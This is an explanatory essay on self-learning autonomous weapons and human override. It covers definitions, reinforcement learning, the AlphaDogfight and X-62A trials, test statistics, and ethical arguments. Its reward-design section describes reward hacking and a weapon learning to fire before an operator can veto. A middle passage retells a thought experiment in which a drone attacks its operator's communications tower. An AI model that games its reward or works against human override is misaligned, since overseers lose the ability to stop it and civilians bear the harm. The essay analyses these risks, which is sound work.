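# Self-learning autonomous weapons: when a human override should remain and who decides

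## What self-learning weapons are and what it means to override one

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A self-learning weapon gets at least some of its behaviour from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A weapon can have either property without the other. Naval mines and the radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, for example, are autonomous, but their behaviour is typically not learned. An override is a human act that stops, changes or forbids an action the weapon would otherwise take. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about how much power people must keep to override these weapons, and philosophers and lawyers began earlier.

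### Selecting and attacking

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, define an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, by its ability to choose a target and apply force to it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American programmes, defines it as a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also describes how such a weapon works. Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of armoured vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who switches the weapon on therefore can't determine in advance what it will hit,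 or exactly when and where, a point the ICRC (2026) repeated in a later position paper. The definition that governments negotiated in Geneva in 2026 is similar.

By this test, a remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot on the ground picks the target, even if software steers the drone or keeps it locked on to that target. The US Department of Defense usefully defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only what an operator has selected. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects one particular formation of enemy tanks and leaves the rest to the weapon. But a weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a class of targets.

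The same drone can be semi-autonomous at one moment and autonomous at another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses "last mile" targeting software for drones that lose contact with their operators. A drone using this software is still semi-autonomous if the operator had already picked the target, but autonomous if the software has to find one.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Wood and colleagues treat such "decision support" as a separate category. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, which merges satellite, radar and other feeds and uses trained models to detect and track objects such as vehicles. People then decide what to do about those objects. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when the evidence contradicts it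 (automation bias).

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that a definition this wide puts landmines and the most sophisticated AI-guided aircraft in the same category. Narrower definitions have problems too. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no autonomous weapons. Some scholars want to include the capacity to learn in the definition. Lundgren and Wood reasonably object that a weapon that rewrites itself in real time would almost certainly fail the testing that any lawful weapon must pass, so this definition would largely decide in advance whether autonomous weapons can be lawful. That is reason enough to define the weapon by what it does and treat learning as a separate question.

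### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. For example, a delivery cart might learn to reach a packing desk on square 5 of a warehouse corridor five floor squares long. The *state* is what the system senses, here just the number of the square. The *actions* are a move left and a move right. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to results. Here the cart gets 10 points for reaching the desk and loses 1 point for every move, which discourages unnecessary moves. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. At first the cart has no useful policy and moves at random.

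The software keeps a score for each action on each square, which estimates the total reward that will follow. All the scores begin at zero. After every move the software corrects the score for the move just made:

new score = old score + α × (reward + best score on the next square − old score)

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. If α is one half and the cart happens to roll right from square 4, it reaches the desk and collects 10 − 1 = 9, so the score for "right from square 4" goes from 0 to 4.5. If the cart next starts on square 3, a move right earns only −1, but the best score on square 4 is already 4.5, so "right from square 3" rises to half of 3.5, which is 1.75. Repeated trips spread the value of the desk back down the corridor until the scores for moving right settle at 9, 8, 7 and 6 from squares 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each is higher than the score for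 moving left from the same square, so the cart has learned the policy "go right" without anyone programming it. The cart still has to try the move that looks worse from time to time, because otherwise it might never find a better route.

Real trials are slow, and with aircraft they are expensive, so developers usually train in *simulation*, where a program computes the result of each action and a crash does no damage. However, the policy fits the simulator, including its mistakes. Where the task has an opponent, developers can also use *self-play*, in which the system plays against copies of itself, so its opposition improves as fast as it does. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor first studied thousands of human games, but AlphaGo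 Zero learned only by playing itself and quickly became far better than human players.

Hua takes this as a sign of great potential for weapons, since such a system can find solutions that no human would have thought of. But success in Go may not carry over to combat, because Go has exact rules, a fully visible board and an undisputed winner, and a simulated battle is not certain to have any of these.

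### Reading a policy, and trusting its score

The cart's policy fits in a table of eight numbers that anyone can check. A combat aircraft's state is a stream of sensor readings with more possible combinations than any table could hold. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of values that training adjusts.

A ship's defensive gun, by contrast, might follow a written rule to fire at any object that approaches faster than a set speed inside a set range. An inspector can read that rule and work out what would happen to a low-flying airliner without running the system. In a neural network there may be no single value that stands for "airliner", so the inspector has to run the system on many cases, watch what it does, and infer from those how it would behave in all the others. Developers still use training because written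 rules, as Hua points out, can't cope with situations that their writers failed to foresee. But the ICRC says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing.

The other difficulty is the reward. Suppose the warehouse changes its scheme and gives the cart one point each time the scanner at the desk registers a parcel. The designers want parcels delivered, but the policy with the highest score may be to roll a single parcel back and forth under the scanner all day. The training has worked, but the score counts scans rather than deliveries. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Improving the learner doesn't fix it, because a better learner is more likely to find the loophole.

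Such loopholes are worse in a weapon. A reward for destroyed vehicles doesn't account for civilians until somebody adds a term for them, which means deciding how many points to deduct for a civilian death. Hua hopes that engineers may one day train weapons to minimise civilian harm directly. Perhaps they will, but training would still require a measure of harm that a simulator can compute. The reward can also work against the override. If only hits earn points, every human veto prevents the weapon from earning some, and training that includes vetoes will favour whatever makes them rarer, such as firing before the operator can react.

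### Frozen, retrained, or learning during the mission

A reinforcement learning system can train while in use, in the place where it operates, which is how Hua describes the method, but it doesn't have to. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by playing against itself, and the method didn't require its makers to keep training it once it faced other opponents. People use "self-learning" for three different arrangements, and much of the argument about control depends on which one they mean.

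**A frozen system** runs a policy that its developers fixed before use. It may have learned all its behavior on its own, but it does not learn in the field. The policy in use is therefore the same one that was tested before fielding, although the enemy and the weather may differ from anything in the tests.

**A system retrained between missions** does not change during a mission. Its developers collect data on what it encountered, then train and install a new version. The new version may be better overall but worse at something the old one did well, so the old version's test results are little evidence of how the new one will perform. The US Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software using new data, and further testing after changes.

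**A system that learns during a mission** changes how it chooses actions while it operates. If it learns by trial and error, it tries actions with uncertain results among real people. The ICRC warns that such a weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun, so that it applies force in ways its user did not foresee. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) examines the problem this creates for the legal review a state carries out before fielding a weapon, since the weapon may behave differently in combat than it did when lawyers examined it.

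Public evidence of self-learning weapons in the field is limited. Existing weapons with autonomous modes generally run on simple written rules. Where armed forces use trained software in drones, public accounts mostly describe models that developers trained beforehand to recognise objects, which puts them in the frozen class. Combat policies trained by reinforcement learning have appeared in simulations and trials, but there is no good public evidence of them in regular service. The evidence of retraining between missions is indirect. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, cites Ukraine as proof that centralised legal review can't keep pace with innovation at the front. This is evidence that weapons are modified quickly, but the changes could be new hardware or a few different settings as easily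 as a retrained policy. No public source confirms that a fielded weapon changes its own policy during a mission, though a secret programme wouldn't appear in public sources.

### The forms of override

"Override" covers several acts, which come at different times and need different things from the operator. The usual terms describe the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

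| Form of override | What the person does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an attack | Says yes to each attack; without a yes the weapon holds fire | In the loop |
| Veto during an attack | Watches, and cancels or suspends the attack | On the loop |
| Recall | Orders the weapon to break off and return | On the loop |
| Change of mission limits | Narrows the area, the time or the types of target | On the loop; out of the loop if only possible before activation |
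| Deactivation | Switches off the weapon or its autonomous mode | On the loop |

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy or the enemy jams the radio link, a weapon that needs approval does nothing, while one that only allows a veto attacks. A weapon that needs approval is also not autonomous, because a person selects its targets. A proposal to replace approval with a veto is therefore a proposal to field an autonomous weapon, though it can sound like a small change in procedure.

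According to the ICRC, a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time today, with mines as the notorious exception. The systems that protect ships and vehicles from incoming fire let the user cancel or suspend an attack. The US Department of Defense defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the operator must be able to act in time. It also requires weapons to finish their attacks within the period and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask for more input. These limits work even when nobody is watching. A shell can't be recalled once fired, but some munitions circle over an area before they strike and could in principle turn back.

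All five affect what the weapon does without changing its policy. A veto stops one attack, but the learned rule that produced the attack stays in place until someone retrains the system or withdraws it.

### The law an override serves

Much of the purpose of these acts is to keep attacks within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. *Distinction* requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. Commanders must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent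 that it would break either of the other rules.

The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements themselves. With an autonomous weapon, they must make them at the moment of activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out. Hua accepts these duties but questions the usual conclusion that a person must approve every attack or be able to override the weapon at any time. A trained system may one day take in more information than any operator and tell targets from civilians more reliably, and such a blanket rule could then lead to more civilian deaths. The argument depends on systems becoming that capable. If one did for some task, an operator who stepped in would usually replace a better choice with a worse one, but would occasionally be the only one to notice something the training never covered. What should happen to the override when the machine is better at the task?

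## Testing the claim that a weapon outperforms its operators

That question only matters once somebody has shown that a machine does the task better than people. Air combat has an unusually detailed public record of such comparisons. Since 2020 the US military has set trained agents (programs that run a learned policy) against human pilots, first in simulation and then in real jets. The agents have done well, but the published results cover few fights, mostly under favourable conditions. None of these trials tested whether a machine can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

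### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, or manoeuvre for a shot at another fighter at close range. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran to find out. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter jet. The agents competed in a three-day final in August 2020, and the winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought a human pilot.

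Heron used reinforcement learning. According to Aviation Week's report *DARPA*, the company trained its agent for about five weeks, through billions of simulated dogfights against a "league" of 102 other agents. In the last round of the tournament, the agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. Its human opponent, identified only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The agent won all five of their fights, which started from neutral positions, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never fired a shot.

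The score means little without the rules. Guns were the only weapon, and the simulator didn't really model a gun. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), written by the team that built the Lockheed agent, explains the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, so nobody had to decide when to fire. The damage was greater at shorter range. A fighter lost if its health score reached zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. Heron's agent won most of its fights with Banger in the first head-on passes, by aiming very accurately.

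Aiming that well requires knowing exactly where the other aircraft is, and the simulator supplied that information. Pope and colleagues describe how each agent received its opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and remaining health, with no sensor error. A pilot in a real fight relies only on his eyes and instruments. He can lose sight of an enemy behind his own wing or in the sun, his radar readings contain errors, and no sensor measures the enemy's remaining health.

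Banger had better information than a real pilot would. The organisers designed his virtual-reality headset's display to match the agent's data, with the range, the closing speed and an enlarged picture of the enemy. But he had to read all this while flying, whereas the agent's software took the numbers in directly. FlightGlobal reported that Banger credited the agent's success to "perfect-state information" and to adjustments faster than a person can make. The headset made the contest fairer, but the contest was still unrealistic because both sides had information that nobody has in war. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

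Banger's habits from training also put him at a disadvantage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* explains that during training, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other and may fire only from certain angles. The simulator enforced neither limit, but Banger said he was still reluctant to fly into positions where he might hit something, and that the agent exploited this. The limits wouldn't apply in combat either, so the agent might keep this advantage outside the simulator, at least against pilots with similar habits. One unrealistic feature helped Banger, who sat in a chair and didn't have to endure the crushing acceleration of the turns he was flying.

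Banger could also learn during the event, while the agent's policy was frozen throughout. He lasted longer in each fight than in the one before. In the fifth, he took the agent down towards the 1,000-foot floor. Benjamin Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials the company's agents had hit the floor almost half the time when they were on the defensive. Heron had worked on that fault before the final, and the agent won the fifth fight too. Banger might have found a tactic that worked repeatedly against the earlier version.

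Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, was cautious about the result. He said simulation is "doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, 2020), and only flight tests could show whether the agent was exploiting a quirk of the software that has no equivalent in real flight.

### The X-62A: safe flight, but no published score

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the Air Force has adapted so that experimental software can fly it. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) is the official account of its first dogfights. In less than a year, the team went from installing agents in the jet to flying them against an F-16 with a human pilot, making 21 test flights and changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the most demanding encounters, the two aircraft flew nose to nose at 1,200 miles per hour and came within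 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent with a switch, but they never had to during the dogfights.

These flights are decent evidence that a learned policy can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft, but the Air Force has not published how often the agent won. Officials withheld the figure for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme by then, said that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing. He has a point, since the aim was to find out whether people could trust such software to fly at all. But without a win rate, the flights are not proof that the software fights better than a pilot.

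Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and made the most specific public remark on the outcome of a real flight. DefenseScoop reported that he called it "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and thought the software would have done better against a less experienced one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the flight covered three versions of the agent in about 10 to 12 situations, or roughly four each. The comparison with AlphaDogfight is loose, because Kendall gave an impression rather than a score and these engagements included simulated missiles as well as guns, but he described a much closer contest than AlphaDogfight's 5–0 result.

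### The flights of 2026

Two of the three main developments of 2026 involve Lockheed Martin, and the numbers for both come from the company.

In February Lockheed announced that its agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026) reports that when the aircraft detected a simulated launch from the ground, the agent took the controls and flew an evasive manoeuvre while the crew stood ready to intervene. Lockheed counts more than 100 "test points", which are planned conditions or manoeuvres in a flight test. No missile was in the air, so the evidence that a manoeuvre would have saved the jet is only as good as the simulation of the missile. Army Recognition gives no figures for how many simulated missiles the agent evaded or how human pilots did against the same launches.

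The second set of tests dealt with AlphaDogfight's greatest weakness. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School ran a programme called HAVE HEAT in April 2026 to show that agents could intercept aircraft using real sensor data. The X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. The sensor tracked a T-38, a crewed jet trainer, and the agent used the readings to fly into position against it, so it had to work with any errors the sensor made.

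Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes the same figure to the company. Lockheed makes both the agent and the sensor. Its release doesn't give the number of attempts, the standard for a successful intercept, or the results of a human pilot using the same sensor. The tests are progress towards realistic conditions, but they can't support a claim that the agent is better than a pilot.

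Both sets of tests used the X-62A, a one-off research aircraft. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an ordinary fleet F-16 modified under the VENOM programme. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA published no performance results. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in real war and how far people could trust it.

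### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p* and each trial is independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five trials and a failure rate of 45%, that is 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. So a system that failed nearly half the time would still have a perfect record in about one in 20 five-trial tests.

Statisticians use this to set an upper bound. They look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening, and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

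upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Heron's fights against Banger |
| 8 | 31% | The HAVE HEAT flights, counting each flight as one trial |
| 27 | 10.5% | The HAVE HEAT intercepts, if all were independent and none failed |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Roughly what it takes to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 |

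The 5–0 result still means that Heron's agent was very probably better than Banger in that simulator. If they had been equally good, the agent would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights. But five fights can't show how much better it was. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. The two agents therefore have identical records against people, even though Heron's beat Lockheed's 16–4.

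The 10.5% upper bound on the failure rate for the intercepts depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that no attempts failed. Lockheed counts the intercepts that the aircraft carried out. If three other attempts failed, the record would be 27 successes out of 30, and the upper bound would rise to about 24%.

The other assumption is that the intercepts were independent. Intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the sensor's calibration, the software version and probably the crew of the target aircraft. Three successes in a row may all be due to a clear sky and a sensor that was working well that day. In the extreme case, where all the intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, there are only eight trials and the bound is 31%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Even the eight flights are not fully independent, because they used the same jet and the same sensor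 in the same month.

The formula also assumes that every trial tests the same system, but a test result is evidence about a particular version of the software on particular hardware. Over the X-62A's 21 early flights, the team kept changing the software. During the missile-evasion tests, engineers studied the flight data, updated the agent and put the new version back on the aircraft within hours. That is a sensible way to develop software, but it means the 100 test points can't count as 100 trials of one agent. Pope and colleagues found that running the same network on a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million. Those differences built up over thousands of control decisions and sometimes turned a win into a loss, so the researchers had to round the network's inputs and outputs to make its behaviour consistent.

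Failure rates below one in 1,000 are very expensive to demonstrate in flight tests. At HAVE HEAT's pace of 27 intercepts in eight flights, the 3,000 failure-free intercepts needed would take about 890 flights, and a single failure would raise the requirement to more than 4,700. Developers can run millions of trials in simulation, but they still need flight tests to check whether the simulator is accurate.

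Running more trials doesn't account for an enemy who adapts. The calculation treats future encounters as random draws from the same conditions as the tests, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the system fails and repeats them. A weapon that fails in one encounter out of 1,000 on a test range could fail in most encounters once the enemy learns what causes the failure. Even in AlphaDogfight, performance varied with the opponent. The version that Lockheed entered had lost 15 of 100 practice fights to one test opponent and 26 of 100 to another. Heron's agent, undefeated against Banger, had 213 kills and 16 deaths against other computers, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

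Finally, showing that a weapon outperforms people requires knowing how often people fail at the same task. A pilot who fails one intercept in ten would still complete 27 in a row about 6% of the time, so without pilots' actual failure rate, nobody can tell whether 27 successes would be remarkable.

### Good at the task is not the same as good at choosing targets

In AlphaDogfight, the only other aircraft was an enemy, so the agent never had to decide whether to attack. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind the trials, told Aviation Week that the agency chose dogfighting because it is "a closed-world problem", with fixed rules that software can learn well. He thought machines were still a long way from making intuitive, higher-level decisions. That was in 2020, and AI has improved enormously since, so his view is weak evidence about what systems can do now. But the later flights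 didn't test higher-level decisions either. The missile-evasion agent had no target to choose, and Lockheed describes the HAVE HEAT agent as flying into position on a jet that the sensor was already tracking.

International humanitarian law requires more than good aim. Suppose an agent damages an enemy fighter and the pilot ejects. The pilot was a lawful target until then, but the law forbids attacking someone who is parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Or suppose an infrared sensor detects a large aircraft near the fighting that doesn't answer the radio. It might be a bomber or an airliner with a broken transponder. Good aim doesn't help the agent decide whether to fire in either case, and it makes a wrong decision more deadly. When an attack is lawful, though, accurate fire is less likely to hit bystanders.

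Testers could compare people and machines on this kind of judgement by giving both the same sensor feeds from staged or recorded scenes with soldiers, civilians, medics and people trying to surrender. They would count attacks on protected people and also failures to attack lawful targets, because a system that never fired would have a perfect record on the first count. Distinction suits such a test fairly well, because the testers know who is who in a staged scene. Proportionality is harder to score because competent military lawyers disagree about it, so the best available standard might be the range of answers from a panel of them. Distinction and proportionality would need separate scores, since a system could do very well on the first and badly on the second.

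A famous story about a skilled machine turning on the person who supplied the judgement came from a thought experiment, not a test. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone trained to destroy missile sites, with a human operator who had the final say. In the story, the operator's refusals kept the drone from destroying sites, so it attacked the communications tower that carried his orders. Asia Times and other outlets reported this as a simulation, and Hamilton later corrected the account.

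Because the story describes a thought experiment rather than a test, it can't show whether or how often a trained system would work against the human override. It does illustrate the known risk that a badly chosen reward can encourage a system to do so.

### A checklist for performance claims

Anyone who has to judge a claim that a weapon outperforms its operators can put these questions to whoever makes it.

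- **Did people and the machine do the same task?** The task should be the one the weapon will perform in service. If the weapon will choose its own targets, a test in which somebody else has already chosen them covers only part of the job.

- **Did they have the same information?** It should also be the information available in the field, with sensor errors, jamming and gaps. Giving both sides perfect data makes a contest fair without making it realistic.

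- **Did they follow the same rules of engagement?** A person who must identify a target before firing will be slower than a machine that need not, and the difference may say more about the rules than about skill. Training habits can have the same effect even when the rules don't formally apply, as Banger found.

- **Were the opponents realistic?** They should be free to study the system and change tactics between rounds, and they should have enough rounds to find a weakness. Banger had five fights, which lasted about ten minutes in all.

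- **Did the test include rare cases?** An event that occurs once in 1,000 encounters has a 97% chance of not turning up in 27 trials. Testers have to create such cases deliberately, including the airliner and the parachuting pilot, and report the results separately so that a good average doesn't conceal them.

- **Did anyone test a person and a machine together?** The choice is rarely between a pilot alone and software alone. DeMay and colleagues say that the goal of the work is to combine people with AI, but AlphaDogfight didn't test any such team. Banger himself said he would like an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shots for him. A team might do better than either partner, or it might do worse than the machine alone if the person keeps interrupting good decisions. To find out, testers need to run all three arrangements on the same cases and record every override, along with what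 would probably have happened without it.

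## Whether better performance justifies removing the human decision

Even if testers staged those scenes and a weapon told lawful targets from unlawful ones more reliably than soldiers could, many people would still object to letting it attack without a human decision. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the ICRC separates objections that depend on the limits of the technology from objections that hold whatever the technology can do. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges campaigners to put human dignity first because the objection that weapons distinguish targets poorly no longer applies once they do it well.

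### The case for the machine

The best-known argument for using such a weapon comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. It has five premises:

1. Soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, and neither law nor training has put a stop to it.
2. Many of these killings come from fear, anger and similar pressures, which a machine need not have.
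3. A machine could therefore come to obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do.
4. Sending that machine instead of soldiers would mean fewer civilian deaths.
5. If one way of fighting works as well as another and kills fewer civilians, armed forces ought to use it.

If all five premises are true, refusing to use the machine leads to more deaths, and there may be what Arkin calls a "moral imperative" to use it. The first four are empirical and the fifth is moral.

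The first premise is hardly in dispute, but the second needs more evidence than Arkin gives. He lists plausible causes of war crimes, including revenge for dead comrades, poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, adds that drone crews get bored and tired, which causes accidents. But a list of causes doesn't show how many deaths each one accounts for. If most wrongful attacks come from bad intelligence, a machine that doesn't get angry or tired will still attack the same targets when given the same intelligence. To confirm the second premise, somebody would have to sort the cases in the investigation files by cause.

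Arkin's most persuasive argument is about self-protection. A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car that isn't slowing down. If he waits until he is sure and the car is carrying a bomb, he dies, so he may shoot a family whose brakes have failed. A machine can wait because only equipment is at risk. However, training doesn't automatically produce this restraint. If the developers deduct points whenever the machine takes damage, training will favour a policy that shoots early, much as a frightened soldier does. An agent trained to win dogfights also has to learn to protect itself. A buyer would therefore need to examine the reward and test whether the system holds fire when waiting may destroy it.

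Arkin is modest about the third premise. His laboratory had built a prototype and tested it in simulation, and he expected machines to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", beginning in narrow situations. Sparrow, a philosopher who supports a ban, concedes that submarines, aircraft and self-propelled guns are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects, particularly inside a marked-off area. Recognising an enemy who can no longer fight remains hard. A badly wounded soldier lying alone may look like one lying in ambush, and a warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat can have the same radar profile as one ready to fire. Only a staged comparison with soldiers could confirm the premise.

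The fourth premise assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. Sparrow expects governments to go to war more readily when they can do so without risking their own troops, as does the philosopher Peter Asaro in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). If the machine halves the share of attacks that are wrongful but the government attacks three times as often, the number of wrongful attacks rises by half. Settling this would require data from whole campaigns, and no one can observe the same war both with and without the weapons.

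Whether refusal leads to more deaths also depends on the alternatives. Asaro points out that remote control already takes the operator out of danger, and that software that identifies civilians better than people do could advise the operator instead of replacing him. Arkin correctly answers that abuses happen with remotely piloted drones too, so the right comparison is between the machine alone and a remote operator who has the machine's advice. If the operator with that advice does as well as the machine alone, Arkin's argument gives no reason to remove him. But he may do worse. Wood and colleagues list worries that such advice can distort a commander's judgement by how it frames a choice, and may even increase harm to civilians.

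Arkin doesn't want to hand every decision to autonomous weapons. He sees them as a supplement to soldiers in narrow settings, and he supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. Elsewhere he writes that he is "not averse to a ban" if they turn out to be unable to reduce civilian casualties.

Sparrow objects to the moral premise. He argues that troops who negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse themselves by pointing out that other troops kill three. He holds that innocent people are entitled to perfect compliance with the law, and that it is fair to demand this of soldiers because they are free to comply. In his view, someone who fields a machine that will inevitably break the law at times can defend the choice only by treating the number of deaths as all that matters.

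Sparrow's argument is right about the person who pulls the trigger. It is less convincing about the commander who decides whom or what to send, because she can foresee wrongful deaths either way, and the duty to take precautions requires her to prefer the means that will spare more civilians. But the argument does affect the baseline for comparison. Commanders can train, rest and discipline their troops, so the machine should have to do better than well-led soldiers, rather than the average soldier in a bad war.

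### The claim to a human decision

Asaro would keep the human decision even if the machine's performance were "measurably better than human performance". He argues that distinction and proportionality impose a duty to think about the lives at stake before taking them, so applying them is more than a sorting task measured by its error rate. An officer may pass this duty to a subordinate, who is then answerable for it, but nobody can pass it to a machine, because a machine can't be answerable for anything.

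He supports this with the rules on civilians who take part in fighting. Under ICRC guidelines, a civilian loses protection only while doing something that is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man who fires at soldiers breaking into his house may be defending his family from looters in uniform, in which case he hasn't joined the war. A weapon's sensor readings could be identical whether he was defending his family or taking part in the fighting.

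A good enough machine might still learn to get such cases right, so Asaro needs a stronger argument, which he draws from the courtroom. People have a right to have another person consider their case, and he thinks no level of accuracy would make an automated judge acceptable. The analogy has an obvious weakness, since war gives nobody a hearing. Soldiers may lawfully kill a sleeping conscript without considering anything about him except that he belongs to the enemy army. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro quotes, say that the objection ultimately rests on a principle that people either accept or don't. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law, which was written for human agents. But lawmakers had no other kind of agent to write for, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines.

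Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity" (quoted in ICRC, *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). He was writing about law enforcement, where the case is easier to make because police officers generally need a reason to use force against a particular person. For war, Heyns (2017) accepts that people stay in the wider decision process, since somebody activates the weapon, but he worries that a computer then determines whom to attack and when.

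Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises Heyns's objections to these weapons. Heyns argues that without human deliberation, the choice of target is arbitrary, and if the choice is wrong there may be nobody to hold accountable. The victim becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and can't appeal to anyone's humanity. He also thinks the weapon compromises the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

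The objection that autonomous weapons attack arbitrarily is debatable. A system that no longer learns and treats like cases alike is, in one ordinary sense, less arbitrary than a platoon whose restraint depends on what happened earlier that day. But it is arbitrary in another sense if nobody can explain why it made a particular attack, which is often true of neural networks.

### Does an artillery shell respect its victims more?

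Dieter Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, is among the firmest critics of the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Artillery gunners already shell trenches full of men they have never seen and know only as a grid reference, and those men cannot appeal to the gunners' humanity. It is hard to say what further indignity the men would suffer if an autonomous weapon killed them instead.

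*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* explains that those who want a ban on grounds of dignity have to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with human dignity. Anonymity isn't unique to autonomous weapons, because an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there. Lack of awareness isn't unique to them either. Michael Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks why a machine's decision should violate dignity at all, and recasts the complaint as one about violence by something without consciousness against something that has it, but this description also fits a tripwire.

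*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, suggests a better candidate, which is that people who plan an attack with an autonomous weapon don't specify when and where force will fall. An officer who orders a barrage on a hillside chooses the place and time, so she can consider who is likely to be there. The difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. She would know almost as much if an autonomous weapon were confined to the same hillside for ten minutes, but next to nothing if it roamed a province for a week.

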